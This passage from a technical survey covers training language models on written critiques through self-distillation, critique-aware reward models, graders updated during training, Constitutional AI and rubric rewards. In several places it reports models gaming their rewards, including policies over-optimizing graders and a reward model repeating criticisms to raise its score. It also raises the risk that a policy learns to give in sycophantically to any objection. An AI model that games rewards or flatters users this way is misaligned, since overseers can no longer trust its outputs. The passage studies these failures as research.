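The policy responded to the feedback in its prompt. On MATH500, it solved 68.5% of problems when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. This responsiveness also made training unstable when the favorable feedback included praise for being concise. The policy wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and was then trained on those answers. Removing comments about length from the feedback stopped the answers from getting shorter.

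Casual comments were also useful. Feedback in the style of an ordinary user led to 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for the style of a professional reviewer under the same settings. Fine-tuning the model only to predict these critiques reduced its average to 9.1%, far below where it started. Predicting critiques helped in experiments by Song and colleagues, but they added it to reinforcement learning and used critiques from a much larger model.

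### Self-distillation without a rewrite

A feedback-conditional policy needs favorable feedback in every prompt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, instead train the policy to behave as if it had already read the critique. Their method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO):

1. The policy answers a prompt.
2. A person, program or AI model gives feedback on the answer.
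3. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, goes through the original answer and calculates the probability of every possible next word at each position. It doesn't write anything new.
4. An update moves the probabilities without feedback toward the probabilities with feedback.

The model with the feedback is the "teacher", and the model without it is the "student". The loss adds up the difference between them over all positions t in the answer:

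loss = Σₜ KL( P(next word | prompt, answer so far) ‖ P(next word | prompt, feedback, answer so far) )

Each update changes only the student's side. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

This example uses Summary A and invented probabilities. The policy wrote "The council voted unanimously on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge until March", and the critique was "The vote was 7 to 4, not unanimous, and the bus detour is missing." For simplicity, suppose only three words could follow "The council voted".

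| Next word | Without the critique | With the critique | Log of the ratio | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unanimously | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +1.10 | 0.49 |
| on | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.29 | 0.21 |

The logarithm of the ratio plays the same role as the normalized score in GRPO. It is negative for "unanimously" and positive for "7", which the policy didn't write. The KL divergence at this position is 1.17. The last column shows the result of one gradient step of size 1 on the numbers from which the model computes these probabilities. After the update, even without a critique in the prompt, the policy is more likely to begin the correct count than to write "unanimously".

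If the probability of "Elm" is 0.97 both with and without the critique, the logarithm is zero and the update doesn't push that probability up or down. After "until March", the teacher should assign a lower probability to ending the summary and a higher one to a sentence about buses. Self-distillation can therefore respond to an omission, which Text2Grad can't mark. GRPO would have given every word in summary A the same negative value.

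The teacher can be the same model as the student, because its advantage comes from extra information in its prompt. Language models can often fix a mistake once the prompt identifies it, and identifying it changes the model's token probabilities mainly where the mistake was. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B initially solved 27.9% of a set of programming problems without feedback, and 42.5% with error messages and a correct earlier attempt in its prompt. Training transferred this advantage to the student, which eventually solved 48.8% without feedback. The student could overtake the original teacher because the two shared weights, so training improved the teacher too.

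The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest tasks, and the feedback came from running the code. GRPO reached 41.2%, and SDPO matched that with a quarter as many generated answers. The feedback used a random half of the tests that produced the final scores, so both results are better evidence of learning these 131 problems than of solving new ones.

Further comparisons help to explain the gain:

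- Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful rewrites, which is close to ILF, reached only 42.7% and needed twice as many generated answers.
- Averaging the word-level values into one number per answer still beat GRPO, though by less than using them separately. The feedback therefore helped by itself, and applying it word by word helped further.
- At an earlier point in training, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with a correct attempt alone and 48.3% with both.

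Error messages were most useful when the policy had also solved the problem at least once. They still provide a signal before the first success, while pass-or-fail scores don't. On very difficult problems, SDPO found a first solution in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

SDPO can also work without a critique, by using a correct attempt as the feedback on a failed one. On science questions and tool use, this averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and the answers were less than a third as long. Much of the text that disappeared was repeated calculations and phrases such as "Wait" and "Hmm".

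Shorter answers may leave out useful expressions of uncertainty. In *A Brief Overview*, Cui, Li and Li (2026) cite research in which self-distillation made a model express less uncertainty, which improved results on familiar tasks and worsened them on unfamiliar ones. A teacher that has seen the solution has little uncertainty to express, but a student may need to express it when working on a new problem. Hübotter and colleagues found only a small loss on four tests of other abilities, with the average score falling from 43.5 to 42.4, compared with 41.8 after GRPO.

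### Training the teacher

SDPO doesn't train the teacher to interpret feedback. The teacher changes only because it shares its weights with the student. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) argue that this eventually halts progress, because as the student absorbs the simple corrections, the feedback changes fewer probabilities and the teacher has less to add. In their programming experiment, the teacher became worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect attempts during SDPO training.

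Their method, variational policy distillation (VPD), alternates between two kinds of update. The first trains the teacher on attempts that a program has marked right or wrong. It uses the quantity

r = β · log( P(attempt | prompt, critique) / P(attempt | prompt) )

where β is a constant that sets the scale. The update raises r for correct attempts and lowers it for incorrect ones. Like KTO, it uses single labeled outputs, because each attempt has its own critique and two attempts therefore never share a prompt. The second kind of update is the same as in SDPO. One teacher update for every five student updates worked best. Training took 30% to 55% longer than with SDPO.

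| Task and model | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 45.61% | 47.33% | 49.62% |
| Science questions, Qwen3-8B | 73.11% | 74.44% | 77.15% |
| Science questions, Qwen3-1.7B | 69.81% | 66.34% | 74.34% |

For the science questions in the table, the feedback was a correct attempt at the same question. When the larger model wrote critiques of its own failed attempts instead, VPD reached 78.14% and SDPO 74.87%.

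The advantage of 2.3 percentage points on LiveCodeBench is small, amounting to about three of the 131 problems. SDPO also looks less impressive in these results, because its lead over GRPO shrank from 7.6 points to 1.7. Li and colleagues used the same base model as Hübotter and colleagues and a similar setup, but their version of GRPO did better. A method's lead over GRPO evidently depends a good deal on how well the researchers tuned GRPO. The science results are stronger evidence for VPD, especially with the smaller model, where SDPO did worse than GRPO and VPD did better than both.

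### When critiques add little

Self-distillation depends on the policy's ability to use a critique, which small models often lack. SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it beat GRPO with the larger Qwen3 models, and its lead grew with model size. Li and colleagues found that SDPO's performance fell almost to zero on a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. VPD delayed this collapse but still ended up behind GRPO. For very small models, Hübotter and colleagues got better results by combining the SDPO and GRPO signals, with 90% of the weight on GRPO.

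Math is also difficult for self-distillation. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition problems, SDPO collapsed, VPD collapsed later, and GRPO did best, with 83.8% on MATH500. They suspect that following the teacher word by word leaves the policy too little freedom to find its own complete and correct argument. Critique-GRPO and the methods of Song and colleagues improved math results, but they also reward the policy directly for correct answers, which SDPO doesn't do. Critiques therefore seem safer in math as an addition to that reward than as a replacement for it.

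Detailed feedback sometimes has no measurable benefit. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, tested SDPO on writing GPU kernels, the small programs that perform calculations on graphics chips, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model already trained with reinforcement learning on similar tasks. Success meant writing a kernel that was both correct and faster than a reference version. Self-distillation succeeded 26.3% of the time with feedback from running the code and 30.4% of the time with the prompt alone. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied widely, so the experiment doesn't show that the feedback did harm.

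Barnes's explanation is that interpreting the feedback in words is redundant because the speed measurement already gives each kernel a detailed score. But a score doesn't explain how to make a kernel faster. A more basic problem is that training lasted only one to five updates, and even after GRPO, which used the speed scores directly, only 30.6% of the model's kernels succeeded, compared with 39.8% without this extra training. Barnes found that the updates made the model concentrate on mediocre solutions and lose the unusual ones that ran fastest. If a few updates make the model worse regardless of the training signal, we can learn little from the comparison about the value of feedback in longer training. The comparison does show that self-distillation can change a model even when the critique contributes nothing, so developers should include a version without the critique in their tests.

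### Learning from wrong critiques

SDPO's loss does not check whether feedback is true, so the calculation for summary A works just as well if the critique is false. This is a minor concern when the feedback is an error message, but a serious one when it comes from a person or an AI critic. In the Critique-GRPO pilot study, only about 60% of GPT-4o's step-by-step critiques of failed solutions counted as valid. Li and colleagues suggest that flawed feedback may partly explain why self-distillation fails in math, but their experiments do not test this separately.

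Methods that score the rewrites have some protection against bad critiques. If a critique leads to a wrong answer, the rewrite gets a low score and the policy learns to avoid it. VPD has a similar safeguard, since training on known outcomes should teach the teacher to discount misleading critiques. Both safeguards need a reliable check, such as a known answer or a set of tests. For stories and advice, the check is usually another AI judge, which may share the critic's mistakes. ILF is more exposed if it selects the summary that follows the critique most closely, because it would then favor a faithful response to a false critique. A feedback-conditional policy is also vulnerable, since false praise teaches it to treat a bad output as a good one.

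A policy could also learn to give in to any criticism. Critique-GRPO asks for rewrites only when every attempt has failed, and Song and colleagues normally end the exchange as soon as an answer is correct. The policy therefore sees criticism almost only when its answer is wrong, and gets no practice defending a correct one. Song and colleagues' second method also trains on the rewriting step, so it could encourage the policy to back down whenever a user objects, which is a form of sycophancy. Developers could reduce this risk by adding false critiques of correct answers and rewarding the policy for keeping those answers. Varying the share of false critiques would also show how many it takes to make each method worse than training on scores alone.

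## Building a reward model from written critiques

Training a policy directly on critiques is limited in practice because each critique concerns one output, and the policy soon writes others that no critic has read. A reward model can judge those new outputs, and critiques can help build it. They can show it which reasons should decide a judgment, or correct its mistakes while the policy is still in training.

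### Generative reward models

A conventional reward model turns an output into a number in one step. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score or verdict. Given the two council summaries, it might write that summary A misreports the vote, then choose B. Writing the assessment lets the model count words or check a calculation before it decides.

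In HelpSteer2-Preference, training a model to imitate people's justifications made its verdicts less accurate. Developers now usually let the model write its own assessments and use reinforcement learning to favor those that end in the right verdict:

1. The model reads a prompt and two outputs that people have already compared, and writes several assessments, each ending in a verdict.
2. A program gives an assessment 1 if its verdict matches the human one and 0 if it doesn't.
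3. GRPO makes the assessments that scored above the group's average more probable.

People only have to supply the verdict, so any set of comparisons will do.

Generative reward models seem to outperform conventional ones only above a certain size. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested both kinds on seven sets of human and automatic judgments. Conventional models with about 8 billion parameters averaged 66% to 69%, while no generative model with 7 billion exceeded 65%. The best generative model with 32 billion parameters reached 73.0%, slightly more than the 71.8% of a conventional model with 70 billion. The models also differed in their training data, so size explains only part of this.

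### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model that guesses which of two outputs is better earns the reward half the time. A bad assessment can therefore easily end in the right verdict, and training then reinforces it. This is less of a problem in math, where a faulty argument rarely ends in the right number, so rewarding correct answers mostly rewards sound arguments.

Wang and colleagues compared models' assessments with the human comments in HelpSteer3. When the verdict was correct, the assessment still did not match the human critics' main points in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts. Wrong verdicts almost always came with a poor assessment.

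*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two OpenAI models judging a pair of responses. A user had asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Experts preferred response B because response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, though B also left out a required idea. Both models chose B. The stronger one, o3, checked the length, noticed the missing name and found three of the experts' four points. The smaller o3-mini found none of them, and instead credited B for its emojis and for a heading that promised to stay under 100 characters.

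A policy in training can exploit such habits, for instance by writing longer summaries if the reward model favors length.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed something like this in *R-Align* with two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three tests. They used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests of quality the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

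This comparison covers only one pair of models, which also differ in size and training, so their reasons may not have caused the collapse. Gemini 3 Pro condensed human comments into the reference reasons for HelpSteer3, wrote the reference reasons itself for the other two tests, and then judged whether the models' reasons matched them. This may help explain why Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest mismatch rate of all the models (5.6% on HelpSteer3).

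Training on verdicts doesn't reliably improve the reasons a model gives and can make them worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match the reference also rose, from 40% to 47%. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, that share barely changed. When Lai and colleagues rewarded a correct verdict only if its reasons matched the reference, the 14B model's accuracy reached 76.3% and its share of mismatches fell to 29%.

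### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

The remedy in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which its inventors call RM-NLHF, is a bonus for assessments that resemble a human critique. An assessment earns

- −1 if its format is invalid,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right,
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the similarity to the human critique is above 0.5.

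The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. To measure similarity, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts the decisive arguments from both texts and counts the matches. Precision is the share of the model's arguments that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's arguments that the model found. The similarity is their F1 score, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

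Suppose a critic prefers summary B because A misreports the vote and omits the bus detour. An assessment that mentions the vote and adds that B is longer has precision and recall of 1/2, so its F1 score is 0.5 and it just misses the bonus. Mentioning the detour as well raises precision to 2/3, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.8, which earns the bonus.

The human critique makes GPT-5-mini's task much easier. On 49 assessments the researchers had labeled by hand, it was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether an assessment was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the assessment with a human critique.

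The reward model still learned to raise its reward without improving its critiques. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, it listed as many criticisms as possible, which lowered its accuracy. When they rewarded F1 instead, it eventually began to repeat the same criticism, so they told GPT-5-mini to check for repetition first.

Most comparison data has no critiques. In the main experiment, only 36,255 of 164,062 pairs had them. For the rest, a second model, MetaRM, predicts the reward an assessment would have earned. MetaRM learns from the pairs with critiques, and the researchers update it at every training step because the assessments keep changing. Without MetaRM, giving the bonus on critiqued pairs and rewarding only verdicts on the others worked worse than ignoring the critiques altogether.

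The critique reward improved accuracy modestly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published averages over seven tests are 64.8% with the reward and 61.6% without it. However, the seven individual scores with the reward average 63.4%, so the gain was probably closer to 2 points than to 3.

The effect on policies was larger. Wang and colleagues used the reward model to train another 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. Because the reward model only compares outputs, they scored the policy's outputs by running a small tournament among them. Four AI judges preferred the resulting policy 52% of the time and a policy trained with a verdict-only reward model 39% of the time, with the rest tied. The preferred policy's answers were also shorter, so the preference wasn't due to longer answers.

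*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes a stricter reward that multiplies the verdict's score by a score for the matched reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing. With this reward, the model recovered 37% of the human reasons, up from 25%. Its accuracy was about 3 points higher on RM-Bench and 7 points higher on JudgeBench than with a reward for verdicts alone. The best of 19 existing models recovered only around 40% of the reasons. Two careful people would also give somewhat different reasons, so 100% is not a realistic target.

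### Criteria drawn from human critiques

A single similarity score doesn't tell the reward model which argument it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep that detail by turning human critiques into lists of specific points. They started from 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a verdict. The method uses two helper models, which developers no longer need once training is over:

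- A rubric generator reads a prompt and two responses and lists one to five points that a good assessment should make. It learns from lists that a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted from the human critiques.
- A verifier checks an assessment against the list and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect.

With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the assessment's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

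and an assessment with the right verdict earns 1 + 0.5q. For the council summaries, the list might say that A wrongly calls the vote unanimous, that A omits the bus detour, and that B gives the correct count. An assessment that covers both points about the vote but forgets the detour has a q of 4/5 and earns 1.4. One that picks B only for its length earns 1. If the first assessment had wrongly claimed that A mentions the detour, q would drop to 4/6, because an error costs more than an omission.

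The lists are also used when all eight assessments of a pair reach the wrong verdict, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. The reward model then revises one of the assessments, using a prompt that includes the labeled points but not which response people preferred. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the original in the group. Critique-GRPO uses rewrites in a similar way, but to train a policy instead of a judge.

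Li and colleagues compared several training methods using the same two base models. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests.

| Training signal | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdicts only | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdicts multiplied by matched reasons | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

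EnGRICH scored about 3 points higher than training on verdicts alone. RM-NLHF barely differed from verdict-only training, which fits the small gain in its own corrected average, though researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own. The multiplied reward can only use pairs with critiques, which left it a fifth of the data, but it still came within a point of verdict-only training.

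The human critiques provided a good starting point, but almost all of the gain depended on adapting their criteria to other kinds of prompts. During training, the rubric generator also learns from the 48,000 pairs without critiques, receiving a higher reward if its lists give higher scores to assessments with the right verdict. When Li and colleagues turned this off, Gemma's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below training on verdicts alone. It was 67.4% when they used the lists only on pairs with human critiques.

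The improvement carried over to a policy trained for 100 steps. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the policy scored 84.8% before this training, 83.7% after training with the verdict-only reward model and 87.1% after training with EnGRICH.

### Updating the grader while the policy trains

RM-NLHF and EnGRICH finish the reward model before policy training begins. As the policy changes, its outputs become less like those in the critics' data, which leads to over-optimization. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) instead collect new critiques during training and use them to correct the reward model. They wanted to know how much a small number of expert critiques could improve a model on tasks that no program can check.

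The experiments used two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment. A copy of the model being trained served as the grader, a generative reward model that scores one output at a time. In place of a human expert, a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for plans) wrote a long critique of an output and then scored the output from 0 to 100.

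Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(expert score after training − expert score at the start) / (best expert score − expert score at the start)

To find the best score, Ye and Benton trained the policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. This raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so a method that raises the story score by 19.5 points recovers 50% of the gap.

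Without the expert's critiques, the grader recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). In both cases the expert's score rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps, while the grader's own scores kept rising.

#### Corrections through the prompt

The first way to improve the grader leaves its weights alone and changes its instructions. For stories, the loop works as follows:

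1. The policy writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. A strong model reads ten of these stories with the expert's and the grader's assessments, and writes a rubric to bring the grader closer to the expert. Ye and Benton generate 20 candidate rubrics and combine the three that agree best with the expert on 800 other stories.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps on the grader's scores.
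4. The expert scores 100 new stories. If the average hasn't fallen significantly, training continues from step 3. If it has, training stops and the loop returns to step 1.

Frequent checks matter because over-optimization was hard to reverse. They also take up most of the expert's time, since each rubric needs only ten critiques, but choosing among rubrics and watching for a decline requires hundreds of scored stories.

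Agreement here means the correlation between the two graders' scores for different outputs to the same prompt. There is a mathematical reason to use it. A small GRPO-style update changes an output's probability roughly in proportion to its advantage, meaning the grader's score minus the average for that prompt. The expected change in the expert's score is then about

η · average of (expert score × grader's advantage)

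where η is the size of the update. This is positive when the two sets of scores are positively correlated. In practice the formula was too optimistic, and the expert's score sometimes fell even though the correlation was positive. It says nothing about larger changes, such as a sudden slide into overlong or incoherent stories. Correlation was still useful for choosing between similar rubrics.

For stories, rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap using about 3,000 expert assessments, 50 times fewer than direct training. Almost all the improvement came from the first update. Giving the grader a few complete expert assessments to imitate, instead of a rubric, mostly led to faster over-optimization. Choosing the stories on which the grader was least certain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random.

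For Haiku 4.5, rubrics recovered about 35% of the gap, slightly less than the 39% the unaided grader recovered. Haiku was already a much better judge than Qwen3-8B, so written guidance had less to add. If this pattern holds, rubrics like these will help today's stronger models even less.

#### Corrections through fine-tuning

The second way is to fine-tune the grader to write the expert's whole assessment, including the score. Every few hundred steps, the expert assesses new outputs and the grader trains on those assessments. These graders were robust enough for Ye and Benton to update them on a fixed schedule, without checking for a decline first.

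| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 8% | 39% |
| Updated rubrics | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, less data | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Fine-tuning needs a large initial set of examples. After fine-tuning on only a few, Qwen3-8B agreed with the expert less than before, and it took thousands of assessments to make it clearly better. The lightest version for stories began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update, while the heaviest began with 20,000 and added 10,000.

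Another test suggests that the later critiques were especially valuable. Ye and Benton restarted policy training from the beginning with graders saved at different stages. The grader built only from critiques of the original policy's stories did not recover the full gap, but the graders from the second and third rounds did. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from early in training. After several hundred steps, the later graders agreed with the expert more than the first one did, because they had been built using critiques of the kinds of stories that optimization produces.

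#### Critiques and scores compared

Ye and Benton also tested what the grader learns from each part of the expert's assessment. They trained one grader only to predict the score, using as much data as the heaviest fine-tuning used. Its scores agreed well with the expert's for a while after every update, but the policy over-optimized it within 200 steps each time.

Other graders learned from critiques through a form of self-distillation. Each grader read a story with the expert's critique and wrote its own assessment and score. The researchers discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique and trained the grader to produce the rest from the story alone. One version saw the expert's critique and score, and another saw only the critique. Both recovered about 80% of the gap with the same amount of data as the lightest fine-tuning, so adding the expert's score to the critique made no measurable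 difference.

This is the strongest evidence so far that critiques can make a reward model more robust, but the comparison does not fully isolate their effect. The score-only grader produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, so some of their advantage may come from reasoning before scoring. Testing a grader that writes its own assessments but learns only from whether its scores match the expert's would separate the effect of reasoning from that of the critiques. The expert also wrote the critiques first and based the scores on them, so the critiques contain much of the information in the scores.

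The experiments have other limits. They cover two tasks, with one or two training runs per method, and runs with identical data could differ noticeably. An AI model, Claude Opus, played the expert, and its critiques are probably more thorough and consistent than most people's. Claude Opus also supplied the final scores, so a recovery of 100% means that it scored the policy as highly as one trained directly, and human readers might rank the stories differently.

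The savings are also measured in samples rather than hours. In SLF5K, writing a critique took people about three times as long as comparing two summaries. If critiques take three times as long as scores, using a third as many samples saves no time, though using a tenth or a twentieth as many still would. Even the lightest fine-tuning for stories needed roughly 7,500 assessments. At 50 minutes each, the median for code reviewers in OpenAI's CriticGPT project, those would take one person about three years of full-time work. Updated rubrics need fewer than half as many assessments, so they may be more realistic for a small group of experts with a weak grader.

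### Turning comments into labels on individual states

A comment can also become training data for a simpler reward model that doesn't write assessments. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) tried this in *From Words To Rewards* with agents that move through an environment. A language model takes a person's comment, the agent's route and the locations of landmarks, and labels particular states (single situations, such as the agent being at a certain position) as good or bad. The reward model then learns from these labels.

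In the main experiment, 26 people guided an agent through a grid containing furniture and other objects. Only the people could see the correct path. For each cell, the reward model keeps two counts, one for good labels and one for bad, both starting at 0.5. The estimated chance that a cell belongs to the path is the good count divided by the total. It starts at 50% and rises to 75% after one good label (1.5 out of 2). The agent then takes the route with the highest expected reward and receives another comment.

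A comment such as "Go above the clock and then through the toilet" also provides information about cells the agent hasn't visited. After a single comment, the agent's error fell by 42%. It fell less with perfectly accurate labels for every cell on the agent's route, because those labels contained no information about where else to go.

After four rounds, 25.5% of the agents trained on comments followed the path exactly, about the same as the agents trained on perfectly accurate labels (25.0%). None of the agents trained on pairwise comparisons followed it exactly. The labels from comments were right 70.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the labels from comparisons. Comparisons give the same label to every cell where two routes differ.

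These results depended on telling people how to write their comments. Without instructions, participants wrote comments such as "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which were useless to a language model that had no information about the path or the star. No agent in this group followed the path exactly. The instructions were only two short paragraphs, which asked people to describe specific steps or places and not to refer to earlier attempts or to things the agent couldn't see.

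Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tested comments on a simulated Rubik's Cube, where the goal was an orange X on the front face. Ten comments were enough to produce the pattern, while ten comparisons brought no real progress. An agent trained on a hand-written reward for each correct square got stuck with three of the five squares right. A person could see this and tell the agent which corner to change.

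The comparison with pairwise judgments used equal numbers of interactions rather than equal amounts of people's time. Each new environment also needed its own carefully written prompt. For language models, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest using a comment such as "the third paragraph is confusing" to label just that paragraph. But an omission from a text would leave no passage to label, whereas a missed cell in the grid can still be labeled.

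## Producing feedback with AI models

In several of the experiments described so far, AI models judged outputs in place of people. When a model does the judging, people influence training mainly through the written criteria the model applies. These may be a few general principles or a detailed checklist for each prompt, and AI models now often write the checklists too.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without asking anyone to label harmful answers. People still compared answers for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they wrote only a few worked examples and a "constitution" of short principles, 16 for critiquing answers and 16 for comparing them.

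Training has two stages. In the first, a model corrects itself. One of the prompts asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi:

1. A model trained only to be helpful recommends an app for the purpose.
2. An instruction asks the model how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
3. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
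4. After up to four rounds, each with a randomly chosen principle, the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers.

The second stage follows the RLHF pipeline, but an AI model makes the harmlessness comparisons. The answers and probabilities below are invented, to take the same prompt through this stage:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two new answers. Answer A only says that it can't help. Answer B also refuses, but explains why and suggests asking the neighbor for a guest password.
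2. A second model reads both answers and one principle, such as to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. It gives A a probability of 30% and B a probability of 70%.
3. The researchers train a reward model on these probabilities. The training mixed 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
4. The policy learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

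The judge's probabilities carry more information than a plain choice. If the judge gives B a 70% chance of being better, the penalty under the Bradley–Terry model is smallest when sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)) = 0.7, so B's reward is 0.85 higher. If the label recorded only that B won, training would keep pushing the two rewards apart. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better than plain choices. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were all close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

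Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it almost never gave evasive answers. However, the comparison favored the new method because the crowdworkers were told to prefer refusals that included an explanation, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the model also became preachy and told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help and required no new human labels.

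Large models produced almost equally harmless rewrites when they skipped the critique, and many critiques were inaccurate or overstated. A model reviewing its own work may also miss the same problems it missed when writing it. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues call this circularity in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI and human labels on the same pairs of answers in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which Bai and colleagues had not done. They called training with AI labels "reinforcement learning from AI feedback". They took pairs that humans had already labeled and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model of the time, label them too. They showed the model each pair in both orders because the order affected its choice. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train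 a copy of the same small policy.

People judged the results. In the table, the starting model is the policy before reinforcement learning, and the last column gives the share of answers people considered harmless.

| | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% wins | 63% wins | 88%, up from 64% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% wins | 64% wins | 76%, up from 64% |
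| AI labels against human labels | 50% wins | 52% wins | 88% and 76% |

AI labels worked as well as human ones for summaries and helpfulness, and better for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds together was no better than training on human labels alone, though the researchers tried only some of the ways to combine them.

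The harmlessness result is harder to interpret because people only marked each answer as harmless or harmful, so an answer that refused a reasonable request would have counted as harmless. The model agreed with human labels on summaries 78% of the time, slightly above the 73% to 77% at which people agree with each other. This comparison overstates the model's performance because the test included only pairs where the human annotator had been very confident.

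Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. The judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was its average rating, weighted by the probability it gave to each number. If it gave 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the answer scored 7.5. The researchers then rescaled the scores. With a small judge, people preferred this version's summaries to those of a policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, this version beat the starting model 66% of the time even though the starting model was also the judge, which suggests that a model can learn something from its own judgments.

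Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and later work has qualified the results. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a 2024 follow-up in which basic AI feedback made answers less harmful but sometimes less correct. The follow-up proposed combining AI and human feedback. The survey describes human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI feedback as consistent but biased, so collecting more AI labels doesn't remove the bias.

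### Rubrics as rewards

A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt, but a principle about harmlessness won't help a judge decide whether a summary of the council's bridge vote is accurate. Developers therefore began to write a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces this development from general principles such as Anthropic's to criteria that serve directly as rewards.

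An AI judge checks each criterion separately. The reward is the weighted share that the output meets:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which describe a mistake to avoid, had a weight of 0.9. A rubric for the council summaries might look like this:

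| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the vote as 7 to 4 (essential) | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions the bus detour (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Names the day of the vote (optional) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids guessing why members voted as they did (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.2 / 2.9 = 0.41 | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 |

If a rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it, the formula gives the pass-or-fail reward commonly used for math. Rubrics extend that approach to questions without one correct answer.

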